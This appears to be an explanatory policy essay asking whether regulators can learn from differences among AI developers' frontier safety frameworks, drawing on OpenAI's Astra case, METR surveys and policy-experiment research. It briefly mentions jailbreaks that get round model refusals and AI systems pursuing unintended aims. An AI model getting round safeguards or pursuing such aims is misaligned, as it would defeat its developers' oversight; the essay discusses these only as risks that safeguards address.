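# Can Regulators Learn from the Differences Between AI Developers' Safety Frameworks?

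## What safety frameworks are and why they have been called policy experiments

A frontier safety framework is a policy that sets out how an AI company will check its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the risks it finds. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most frameworks cover three dangers: help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

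Developers (the companies that train frontier models) wrote the early frameworks voluntarily, and the frameworks differ in the dangers they cover, the safeguards they require and who makes the final decisions. Several of the people behind the idea of safety frameworks have argued since 2023 that governments can benefit from these differences. They claim that the frameworks can serve as a testbed: companies try rules out on themselves, outsiders compare the results, and legislators can then write better laws than they could have from scratch. Whether this claim holds depends a good deal on what one expects regulators to learn.

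### How a framework works

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, called it an if-then commitment in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to add them. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects them next year gets real protection, and a sceptic expects to do little beyond running the tests.

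The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as filters on its answers or protection of its weights against theft. (The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and may be able to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.)

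The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what that person could have managed with the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found then does not reach the threshold.

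The ideal test of whether a model helps people build weapons, as Karnofsky's primer describes it, would recruit determined people without expertise, tell them to build and release a weapon, give only some of them the model, and count the successes. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. OpenAI has automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and the questions cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a real attacker might find a way round the refusals. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to draw out the dangerous ability, can then confirm or correct the automated results. OpenAI bases its final decision on all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, rather than on a score alone.

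If the model crosses this threshold, OpenAI must protect the weights to a specified security standard and have protections against misuse in place before any outside release. It can argue that these protections suffice because the model refuses and withstands "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round refusals), because monitoring catches abusers before they do unacceptable harm, or because only trustworthy people have access. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process without a person. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

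The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the test results and a report on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. Senior leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may test or advise when OpenAI thinks the case warrants it, but they have no vote.

Definitions of harm matter a great deal and are easy to overlook. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

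OpenAI applied the cybersecurity part of the same framework to Astra, a then unreleased model, in 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in the model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

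OpenAI took the first steps in that case before it had established that the ability was present, because it could no longer show that the ability was absent. The same had happened in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing failed to rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help. In practice, the way a company applies an if-then rule depends heavily on how much doubt it will tolerate before it acts.

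### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and Google DeepMind published its framework in the first half of 2024. All three companies presented their documents as provisional. Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory, OpenAI called its own a "living document", and Anthropic described its own as a best guess that it expected to correct.

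The idea spread through diplomacy at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and each agreed to publish a framework. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published frameworks in its March edition. In December METR still counted twelve: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no such framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

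The texts also keep changing. According to METR's *Published company policies*, thirteen months passed between versions 1.0 and 2.0 of Anthropic's framework, but Anthropic published four versions between February and May 2026. It has since reached version 3.4. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its framework too. Anyone comparing the two companies' approaches therefore has to specify which month's versions they are using.

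Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains similar provisions for its signatories. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document to show how its practices correspond to both.

### The testbed claim

The claim goes back to the same month as Anthropic's first policy. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, posted in September 2023 when the organisation still used the name ARC Evals, METR listed five things that a good framework should contain:

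- limits, meaning the observations that would show a model to be too dangerous to scale up further;
- the protections needed to contain the risk;
- procedures for evaluation that catch warning signs early;
- a response, including readiness to pause, if the protections are not ready in time;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its word.

METR's longer-term interest was in public rules that would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to restrict models when nothing else would contain the risk. Writing such rules means settling a huge number of details, including which tests to run, how often to run them, and which protections go with which danger. Companies can draft, try and change a policy much faster than a legislature can, so METR thought that voluntary frameworks could give the world "practice" for the rules to come. It called them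 a "testbed for processes and techniques".

METR also forecast that, within a few months, more than one developer would have adopted a reasonably strong first framework. Outsiders would then compare, criticise and stress-test the frameworks while the developers ran the tests and worked out the logistics. Eventually more than one developer would have a strong, field-tested framework, and regulators could draw on its practices and the staff who had carried them out. METR added that regulators need not copy the frameworks and would probably want higher standards than companies had set for themselves.

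On numbers alone, the opening forecast came true within three months, when OpenAI published its beta version. Whether the early frameworks were "reasonably strong" is a matter of judgement. METR also expected a narrower role for outsiders than the word "testbed" may suggest. It expected them to read the policies closely and attack their weak points, while developers found out what was workable. The forecast does not mention anyone measuring which developer's framework prevented more harm.

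METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer frameworks as a substitute for regulation. It said so explicitly in an edit of 26 October 2023, after some readers had worried that the post would leave the opposite impression. It also acknowledged that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, that nobody could be sure of building tests that gave reliable warning without constant false alarms, and that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. METR suggested an escape clause for that last case. A developer that had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, might in some scenarios carry on, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe.

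The September 2024 primer included the idea of "battle-testing" a possible framework for regulation. In December, Karnofsky (2024) made a fuller case in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasting AI with industries whose risks are well understood. Nuclear plant operators can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that might damage the reactor core, and drug companies can run trials that measure health outcomes chosen in advance. For AI-assisted weapons, there were no past cases to study and no statistics for estimating frequency. Karnofsky thought mature risk management could easily take decades to develop.

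Waiting for it would mean either halting AI development for that long or going without safeguards. Bengio and colleagues have since described much the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work and delay can leave society exposed. Karnofsky proposed treating risk management as software companies treat a new product, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong, and improving it. On this view, critics should watch how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list their open questions and eventually answer them, rather than fault a first framework for lack of rigour. Karnofsky admitted that the record at the time was thin by that standard, with few public revisions and many companies that had published nothing.

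Karnofsky did not think governments could work the same way, because every amendment to a statute reopens the political fight. He suggested lighter measures, including laws that require companies to publish risk practices with certain broad features, such as outside audits, but let them decide the details.

The analogy with products is imperfect because it can take much longer to find out whether a safeguard works. A company learns within weeks whether customers like a new product, but years may pass before a serious attacker tests a safeguard against bioweapons. In that time, the company learns mainly what the safeguard costs, how often it blocks harmless requests, and how much staff time it takes. This information is useful, but the company can make many revisions without finding out whether the safeguard would stop such an attacker.

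Karnofsky's essay discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage to Anthropic's president. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time to work mainly on its framework. METR's 2023 post thanks Karnofsky for help with framing and language, and METR was then consulting with several parties on such policies. These connections don't make the argument wrong, but the people who did most to popularize the testbed claim had also helped design the frameworks they were recommending.

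In 2026, around the time Anthropic rewrote its policy in light of what it saw as design flaws, Karnofsky described three goals behind the original idea. One was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because falling short of a public standard is embarrassing. Another was to provide a testbed for regulation, since practices that developers had adopted, or at least endorsed, would be easier to turn into rules. The third was to build common knowledge about the risks and possible remedies. By his account, a long voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. METR's 2023 version of the testbed idea had stressed working out the details, but Karnofsky put at least as much weight on making rules politically easier to pass.

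### States as laboratories

The same idea appears earlier in American constitutional law. Oklahoma once required a licence to make and sell ice, and applicants had to show that the existing supply was inadequate. The New State Ice Company, a licence holder, sued Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence. Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts that the Supreme Court sided with Liebmann in 1932 and barred enforcement of the law. The majority held that a state cannot justify infringing constitutional liberty by calling its law an experiment.

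People still quote Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent when states try something new. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)* quotes him as writing that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory", and may do so "without risk to the rest of the country".

The testbed claim resembles Brandeis's argument about states, but the analogy is loose. Brandeis argued that states should be allowed to experiment, and his famous sentence contains no method by which Kansas could have found out whether Oklahoma's ice law had worked. A state legislature also makes rules for other people, whereas a developer writes a framework for itself and can amend it when it becomes inconvenient. Brandeis's clause about risk does not carry over to developers. Oklahoma's ice law applied only within the state, but a developer can sell the same model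 in dozens of countries. If the model's safeguards fail and someone uses it to start an epidemic, the victims will include people who are not the developer's customers.

### Three readings of the claim

People who call frameworks a testbed can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not support another.

In the most modest sense, calling frameworks policy experiments means that they show what is feasible. If a developer tests every major model for its ability to help with bioweapons and still releases products, then such testing is possible, and a regulator can ask what it cost and what went wrong. This feasibility evidence shows that a measure can be carried out in practice, and at what cost. A single company can provide it without being compared to any other. But the evidence may not apply to other companies, since a routine expense for OpenAI could ruin a developer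 a hundredth of its size.

A stronger interpretation is that the differences between frameworks show which design works better. To draw that conclusion, a regulator would need effectiveness evidence, meaning evidence that a measure reduces harm compared with what would have happened without it. A company's account of how smoothly its tests ran does not provide that. In a 2023 post, METR hoped that existing practice would make regulation better targeted, more effective and more practical. Experience inside companies can plausibly make regulation more practical, but the claim that it makes regulation more effective is about harm and would need a different kind of support.

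The political reading is that a measure becomes easier to require once companies already carry it out. Karnofsky has come to rely on this reading after seeing how much policymakers care about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down. It could be true even if nobody had learned anything about safety, because a law can spread a useless practice as easily as a good one. It is also unclear which way the effect runs. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practice would serve as a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and accepted that it might be the best available if political will was weak.

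In METR's December 2025 survey, all twelve frameworks included safeguards on the release of models, but only eight included conditions for halting development. A legislator could infer from those numbers that release safeguards would be easier to require than halting conditions, but not which of the two would prevent more harm.

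## What a policy experiment needs before anyone can learn from it

Finding out whether a safety measure reduces harm requires a fair comparison of outcomes, which is much harder to get than a variety of policies.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "experiment". *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) opens with a dictionary entry that defines it as either a test under controlled conditions or an innovative act. Brandeis meant an innovative act, but researchers usually mean something stricter. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley) defines an experiment as research that changes one thing and observes the effect on another.

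To learn from differences between policies in this stricter sense, an observer needs five things:

- policies that differ in what people do, and not only in their wording;
- an outcome that everyone measures in the same way;
- a credible counterfactual, meaning a good estimate of what would have happened in the same place, over the same period, under a different policy;
- no interference, so that one place's policy leaves other places' behaviour and outcomes alone;
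- enough cases to make chance, or the peculiarities of one place, an unlikely explanation.

### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

The American psychologist Donald Campbell spent much of his career working on what to do when these conditions are only partly met. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he complained that most social programmes ended without an interpretable evaluation, and used a traffic campaign to explain why.

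Connecticut had a record number of road deaths in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered an unusually severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 that year to 284 in 1956. Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives and was definitely worthwhile.

Nobody disputed the death counts, but many things besides the crackdown could have caused the drop. The weather in 1956 might have been unusually dry, or more drivers might have started wearing seat belts. Deaths also varied a good deal in years without a crackdown, and three other yearly drops between 1951 and 1958 were almost as large.

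The timing was a bigger problem. Ribicoff acted because 1955 had been exceptionally bad, and an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a better one whatever the governor does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Campbell thought that mistaking it for the effect of a reform was probably the most common form of self-deception in writing about social reform. He sarcastically advised officials who needed a success to pick the very worst year and the very worst place, because improvement was then almost certain.

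Campbell still saw value in the evidence. He would reject a result only if a rival explanation was plausible, not merely possible, and he wanted researchers to check weather records and seat belt sales. With the sociologist H. Laurence Ross, he compared Connecticut's figures for 1951 to 1959 with those of four similar states. Deaths also fell in those states in 1956, so the crackdown could not explain the whole drop in Connecticut. But Connecticut's death rate fell faster than theirs over the next three years, and the two researchers concluded that the crackdown had some effect, though they did not endorse the governor's figure of 40 lives.

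They could make this comparison only because each state set its own policy on speeding and the neighbours had not all changed theirs at the same time. Campbell disliked the "wasteful and unjust diversity" of state laws, but he wanted researchers to use it while it lasted. He also wanted central governments to vary their programmes deliberately, ideally by lot, so that there would be something to compare. He warned that a reform has to be abrupt to be studied this way, because the effects of a gradual one can't be told apart from the effects of other changes.

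### Separating the policy from whoever chose it

The four other states helped show what would have happened in Connecticut without the crackdown, but they were still different states. Statisticians use a notation called potential outcomes to show what can go wrong in such a comparison.

Take two invented AI developers. A has a strict safety policy and B has a lax one. Write Y(A, strict) for the number of incidents that A would have in a year under the strict policy, and Y(A, lax) for the number it would have in the same year under the lax one. The effect of the strict policy on A is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both numbers, because A follows only one policy at a time, so an outsider has to compare A with B instead:

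Y(A, strict) − Y(B, lax) = [Y(A, strict) − Y(A, lax)] + [Y(A, lax) − Y(B, lax)]

This is only arithmetic, since Y(A, lax) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. But it splits the observed gap into two parts:

observed difference = effect of the policy on A + selection bias

Selection bias is the gap in outcomes that would remain if both companies followed the lax policy. It comes from differences between the company that chose the strict policy and the one that didn't.

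Suppose that A has 2 incidents a year and B has 4. A also has more careful engineers and more cautious customers, so it would have had only 2.5 incidents even under B's lax policy. The difference is then 2 − 4 = (2 − 2.5) + (2.5 − 4). The policy accounts for 0.5 of the 2-incident gap, and the differences in engineers and customers account for 1.5.

A regulator cannot see the 2.5, and other values would fit the public record equally well:

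| A's incidents under the lax policy (unseen) | Effect of the strict policy on A | Selection bias | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |

In the last row, the strict policy makes A slightly less safe, but A still looks twice as safe as B. Watching the same two companies for longer would not help. A hundred years of records might show very precisely that A averages 2 and B averages 4, but we still would not know what A would have averaged under the other policy. Adding more companies does not remove the bias either if careful companies tend to choose strict policies.

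A regulator who attributed the whole gap to the policy would expect a strict rule to bring B down from 4 incidents to 2. If the rule reduced B's incidents by the same amount as A's, B would still have 3.5. The reduction might also be larger at B than at A, because a careless company has more to correct, or smaller, because B's staff might follow the rule half-heartedly.

Selection can also make a good policy look bad. Campbell contrasted college with job training. Talented and well-connected people are more likely to attend college, so a simple comparison of earnings exaggerates its benefit. Job training goes to people struggling to find work, so comparing them with everyone else makes the training look less useful than it is. An official who wanted the training to look better could compare those who finished the course with those who dropped out. The finishers would probably be more determined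 and have more support at home, so they would do better even if the course had taught them nothing.

### Interference, record-keeping and small numbers

The notation Y(A, strict) also requires that A's incidents depend only on A's policy. If B's policy affects them too, which is called interference, A's record under the strict policy is no longer a single number. A might have 2 incidents when B is lax and 3 when B is strict.

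If Connecticut's fastest drivers had responded to the crackdown by speeding in a neighbouring state instead, deaths would have fallen in Connecticut and risen next door. The comparison with other states would then have counted the same deaths twice in the crackdown's favour. State lotteries did have such spillovers. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) describes how states copied their neighbours' lotteries because people were travelling out of state to buy tickets. One state's lottery changed its neighbours' finances and then their policies, which left fewer unaffected states to compare it with.

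Measurement can go wrong even without spillovers. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, recorded petty thefts rose sharply. Wilson had predicted this, because his reform included making officers record complaints they had been omitting. Recorded killings hardly moved, presumably because a killing is much harder to omit. Anyone who judged the reform by its theft figures would have concluded that it had increased theft. Campbell therefore advised reformers to keep an imperfect way of counting rather than change it along with the policy, and to use several measures with different weaknesses. He also expected officials to tamper with any statistic that the public used to judge them.

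Campbell thought social scientists needed to repeat their trials far more often than physicists do, because the effect of a reform depends on local circumstances that nobody has fully identified. Having few cases also makes it hard to separate the effects of different policies. If two states differ in ten policies and one has fewer deaths, no statistical method can show from those two death rates which policy was responsible. Rare outcomes make this harder, because most places will record none in most years.

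### Why governments may not run the experiments others need

Economists have also asked whether governments left to themselves would try enough different policies, and whether what they tried would be useful to other governments.

Rose-Ackerman (1980) argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* that politicians will try fewer risky new policies than the country as a whole would want. A politician who tries one may lose the next election if it fails. If it succeeds, politicians elsewhere can copy it without having taken the risk. Each politician would therefore rather wait for someone else to go first, which economists call free-riding.

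The legal scholars Tyler and Gerken (2021) add in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* that state officials have small budgets, short legislative sessions and little expertise. Yet American states still produce many new policies, on issues from fracking to voter identification. Tyler and Gerken attribute many of the most important ones to interest groups, activists and donors, who supply the research, draft text and political pressure. After Republicans won full control of Iowa's government in 2016, for example, the state passed a law on public-sector unions that drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative-leaning group.

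Such laws may still be informative, because anyone can look at what happened afterwards. But the groups behind them push the same policy wherever they have influence, rather than trying to find out what works. The states that adopt it therefore already differ politically from those that do not, so comparisons between them are subject to selection bias.

Free-riding does not always reduce variety. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, considers governments that have several new policies to choose from. A government learns more by trying a different policy from its neighbour's than by repeating one it could watch, so being able to observe each other can lead governments to try a wider range of policies.

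In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (working paper 2013, journal article 2015), Callander and Harstad are less optimistic about what this spreading out achieves. In their model, governments can become too different to learn from each other, and may do so deliberately.

In one model of policy experimentation, two districts both want to reform something, such as health care, but one prefers more redistribution and the other a freer market. Each district picks a version of the reform, then decides whether to pay for a trial, which may or may not improve that version. After both have seen the results, each keeps its own version or adopts its neighbour's. The drawback of adopting the neighbour's version is that it is further from what the district originally wanted.

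Copying is useful only when one trial succeeds and the other fails. If the districts cared about their joint welfare, each would choose a version somewhat closer to its neighbour's than it would otherwise like, so that copying would be a smaller compromise, unless their preferences were very far apart. But each district cares only about itself and wants its neighbour to run a trial too. A neighbour that expects to copy an attractive success may not run its own trial. So the district makes its version less attractive to copy, and may even choose something more extreme than it wants.

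In one of the numerical examples, success is worth 1, a trial costs 0.25, and one trial in three succeeds. A district on its own would run the trial, because the expected gain of 0.33 exceeds the cost. If a neighbour is already testing an identical reform, the district's own trial makes a difference only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens with probability 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. The expected gain is then also about 0.22, which is less than the cost, so the district waits.

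If the two versions are far enough apart, a district's own trial becomes worthwhile again, because success would spare the district from adopting a reform it dislikes. In Callander and Harstad's model, a district's loss from a reform grows with the square of the reform's distance from what the district wants. If the two districts' preferred versions are 0.3 apart, their formula implies that the districts will choose versions about 0.83 apart.

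Now suppose both districts expect a central government to compare the results later and impose one version on everyone. It will choose a successful version over a failed one. If both succeed or both fail, it will choose the one closer to the median voter, the person in the middle of the political range. A district without its own trial would risk having to live with its neighbour's version even if that version failed. This gives it a stronger reason to run a trial, so the neighbour no longer has to choose as distant a version to make it do so. The central government is also more likely to choose a moderate version.

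With the same numbers, the two versions end up about 0.56 apart instead of 0.83. On average both districts are better off, although the common rule will sometimes force one of them to give up a version that worked.

Convergence does not always hinder learning, because a district can use its neighbour's results only if the two reforms are reasonably alike. But if the reforms are identical, the trials can show only whether that one design works, not whether another would have worked better. The desirable amount of variety depends on whether the aim is to copy a success or to compare designs.

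In the basic version of the model, a later common rule can beat independence only if each trial is more likely to fail than to succeed, and its advantage disappears as the number of districts grows. When one trial in three succeeds, three districts are enough to make independence better. With fifty states, the chance of success would have to be below 2% for a common rule to do better. This is a narrower case for a common rule than Callander may suggest when the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) quotes him as saying that federal guidance was "exactly what's needed" to unleash the states as laboratories. The case is stronger if districts benefit from having the same policy as their neighbours. Callander and Harstad also show that a payment from the copier to the innovator can bring districts together without forcing the same policy on both.

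The model leaves out the problem that concerned Campbell, which was how to tell whether a trial has succeeded. In the model, everyone can see this immediately. In Connecticut, even with nine years of data and four comparison states, two researchers could conclude only that the crackdown had probably done some good.

### Forty years of policy trials in China

Central governments can run policy experiments as well as independent states can, by trying different policies in different regions, as Cai and Treisman (2007) point out in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*. China seems to have done this more systematically than any other country. Its ministries test a policy at "experimentation points" before deciding whether to adopt it nationally.

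In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. The collection includes failures as well as successes, and only about 54% of the policies became national policy.

Under official guidance, trial sites should be fairly representative of the country. For each experiment, Wang and Yang compared income per person in places that took part and places that did not, using figures from the year before the trial. The trial sites were richer in 80.7% of the experiments. In about half of all experiments, the difference was statistically significant by a fairly lenient standard.

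Political ambition explains part of this. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were noticeably more likely to be promoted, and places whose leaders had more to gain from promotion took part in more trials. Personal connections also mattered. When someone who had once worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned about 29% more experiments to that province.

Officials also tried harder during a trial. Each additional experiment was associated with a rise of about 5% in the local government's spending on the relevant area, such as farming or infrastructure. Wang and Yang found no such rise in places that had not been trial sites when the policies went national. So the trials tested each policy together with extra money that the rest of the country would not get.

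A researcher might correctly measure a policy's effect in rich, highly motivated counties and still be wrong about what it would do elsewhere. This problem is separate from the selection bias in the equation. One long-running trial gave counties more control over their own finances. Richer counties joined early and their economies benefited, while poorer counties did worse under the reform. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out if the government had extended the reform to the whole country, which it did not do.

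The central government could in principle have allowed for all this when it read the results, but it seems to have done so only in part. Wang and Yang looked at counties that received a windfall from land sales during a trial, for reasons unrelated to the policy. When a county's land revenue doubled in this way, the policy on trial there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Across the policies that did go national, the effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller outside the trial sites than inside them. That figure comes from a simple correlation, so it only roughly indicates how misleading the trial results were and can't be used to correct the results for a particular policy. These figures are from the 2021 working paper, and the journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), kept the same main conclusions.

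None of this shows that China would have done better without trials, and Wang and Yang do not claim that it would. In a later paper, *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) used millions of policy documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that local governments adapted policies less to their own conditions after the central government tightened its control in 2013. In the working paper version of that article, Luo and colleagues (2025) judged that the economic costs of centralising policy had significantly outweighed the benefits.

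The Chinese officials resemble what Campbell called "trapped administrators", who have promised so much for a reform that they cannot risk an honest evaluation. He proposed that politicians commit to solving the problem rather than to a particular solution. They would announce that they were trying Policy A and would switch to Policy B if things had not improved after five years, so they would already have a plan if the trial failed.

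### Children's health insurance

Governments sometimes learn from each other. In the late 1990s, American states began running their own versions of a federal programme to insure children from poor families. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) studied how states changed those versions between 1998 and 2001. He treated each pair of states in each year as a separate case and checked whether one state's policy moved towards the other's. This let him test whether states imitate successful programmes more often than failing ones.

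Volden found strong evidence that they did. Success mattered most for changes that lowered the cost of a programme, and for changes made by legislatures rather than administrative agencies.

Conditions for learning were unusually good because many states were running variants of one programme at the same time, and each could count the children it had insured without waiting decades. But the finding covers only how legislators used evidence of success, not whether that evidence was right. A state could have had good results because its economy was booming, and others might still have copied its policy. Copying is also hard to distinguish from two states reaching the same conclusion independently, as Volden and two colleagues pointed out in later work.

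The Center for the Study of Federalism notes that legislators can learn from a policy's political success as well as from its results. A law that helps its sponsors win re-election may therefore spread whether or not it achieves its purpose.

### Questions to ask about safety frameworks

Feasibility evidence, which a single AI developer can supply, needs much less than this. Before concluding that one framework prevents more harm than another, a regulator would have to ask:

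- Do the developers behave differently, or do only their documents differ? Two companies may describe the same test in different words, or apply the same words in different ways.
- Do they all count the same outcome in the same way? A company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it, just as recorded theft rose in Chicago when the police began writing it down.
- What would this developer's record have been under another framework? Careful companies may prefer strict frameworks. A company may also tighten its framework after a bad year, in which case some improvement would be likely anyway.
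- Could one developer's policy have changed another's results? People whom one company blocks may move to a competitor, and a safeguard that one company invents may soon be in use at the others.
- Are there enough cases? If the twelve frameworks in METR's count differ in more than twelve ways, a comparison of those companies' records cannot separate the effect of each difference.
- Would the measure work as well at a company that had not volunteered for it? The volunteers may have more money and more enthusiastic staff, like the counties that joined China's trials.
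- Does the company that reports the result need it to look good? Failures are easier to believe in, and to learn from, when the company has said beforehand what it will try next.

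## What the texts of the frameworks show: differences, copying and convergence

Several groups of researchers have compared the published frameworks, and their results can look contradictory. One group found that the frameworks share most of their contents, while another judged that even the best contains only about a third of what it should.

### Counting elements and scoring details

METR's December 2025 survey checked twelve frameworks for nine elements:

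| Element | Frameworks with it | Developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on release | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
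| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | none |

Altogether, the frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements. This count does not distinguish between the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, because each contains all nine elements.

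Frameworks can contain the same element in very different forms, though. METR's definition of accountability requires only that a developer intends to set up oversight. The dangers covered also vary. Cohere's framework concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation as a threat. METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially.

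Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve frameworks with an outside standard of 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every framework on every criterion and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 judgements.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice of any company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the hypothetical company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. For risk analysis, the figures were 39% and 17%. One explanation they suggest is that companies can borrow governance practices from other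 industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still have to be invented.

The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they assess the frameworks at different levels of detail. METR gives a developer full credit for having a capability threshold. Stelling and colleagues also check whether the developer states in measurable terms how much risk it is willing to accept, and every company scored below 25% on this criterion. Developers tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Many also wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development.

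The 54% composite is the closest anyone has come to measuring what developers could gain from reading each other's frameworks. Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment to a measure makes it harder for others to call that measure impractical. This is true up to a point, but a written commitment shows only that a company was willing to make a promise, and the evidence that the measure is feasible comes when the company keeps it. No company has adopted all the best practices together, and some may need the same money and staff. The composite is also probably a little too high, because scoring is subjective and taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select scores that were too generous.

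A higher score also doesn't mean less harm. Anthropic's framework resembled established risk management more closely than Cohere's did. Regulators would want to learn from the testbed whether that resemblance helps prevent an AI catastrophe, so they can't assume it does when deciding which framework is better.

### What has changed since the comparisons

METR's count covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and version 2 of OpenAI's. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced those versions. OpenAI was still using version 2, from April 2025, when it assessed Astra in September 2026.

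Google DeepMind made a fairly modest change in April. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may arise before a model reaches one of the existing thresholds. The new levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research, and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), but not cybersecurity.

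Anthropic changed its framework much more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own. Its main reason was that if a careful developer paused by itself, the least careful ones might set the pace.

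Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, which depend on what its competitors are doing. If METR repeated its survey now, it could reasonably record that Anthropic has conditions for halting development, as it did in 2025, and its table would not show that the commitment has changed.

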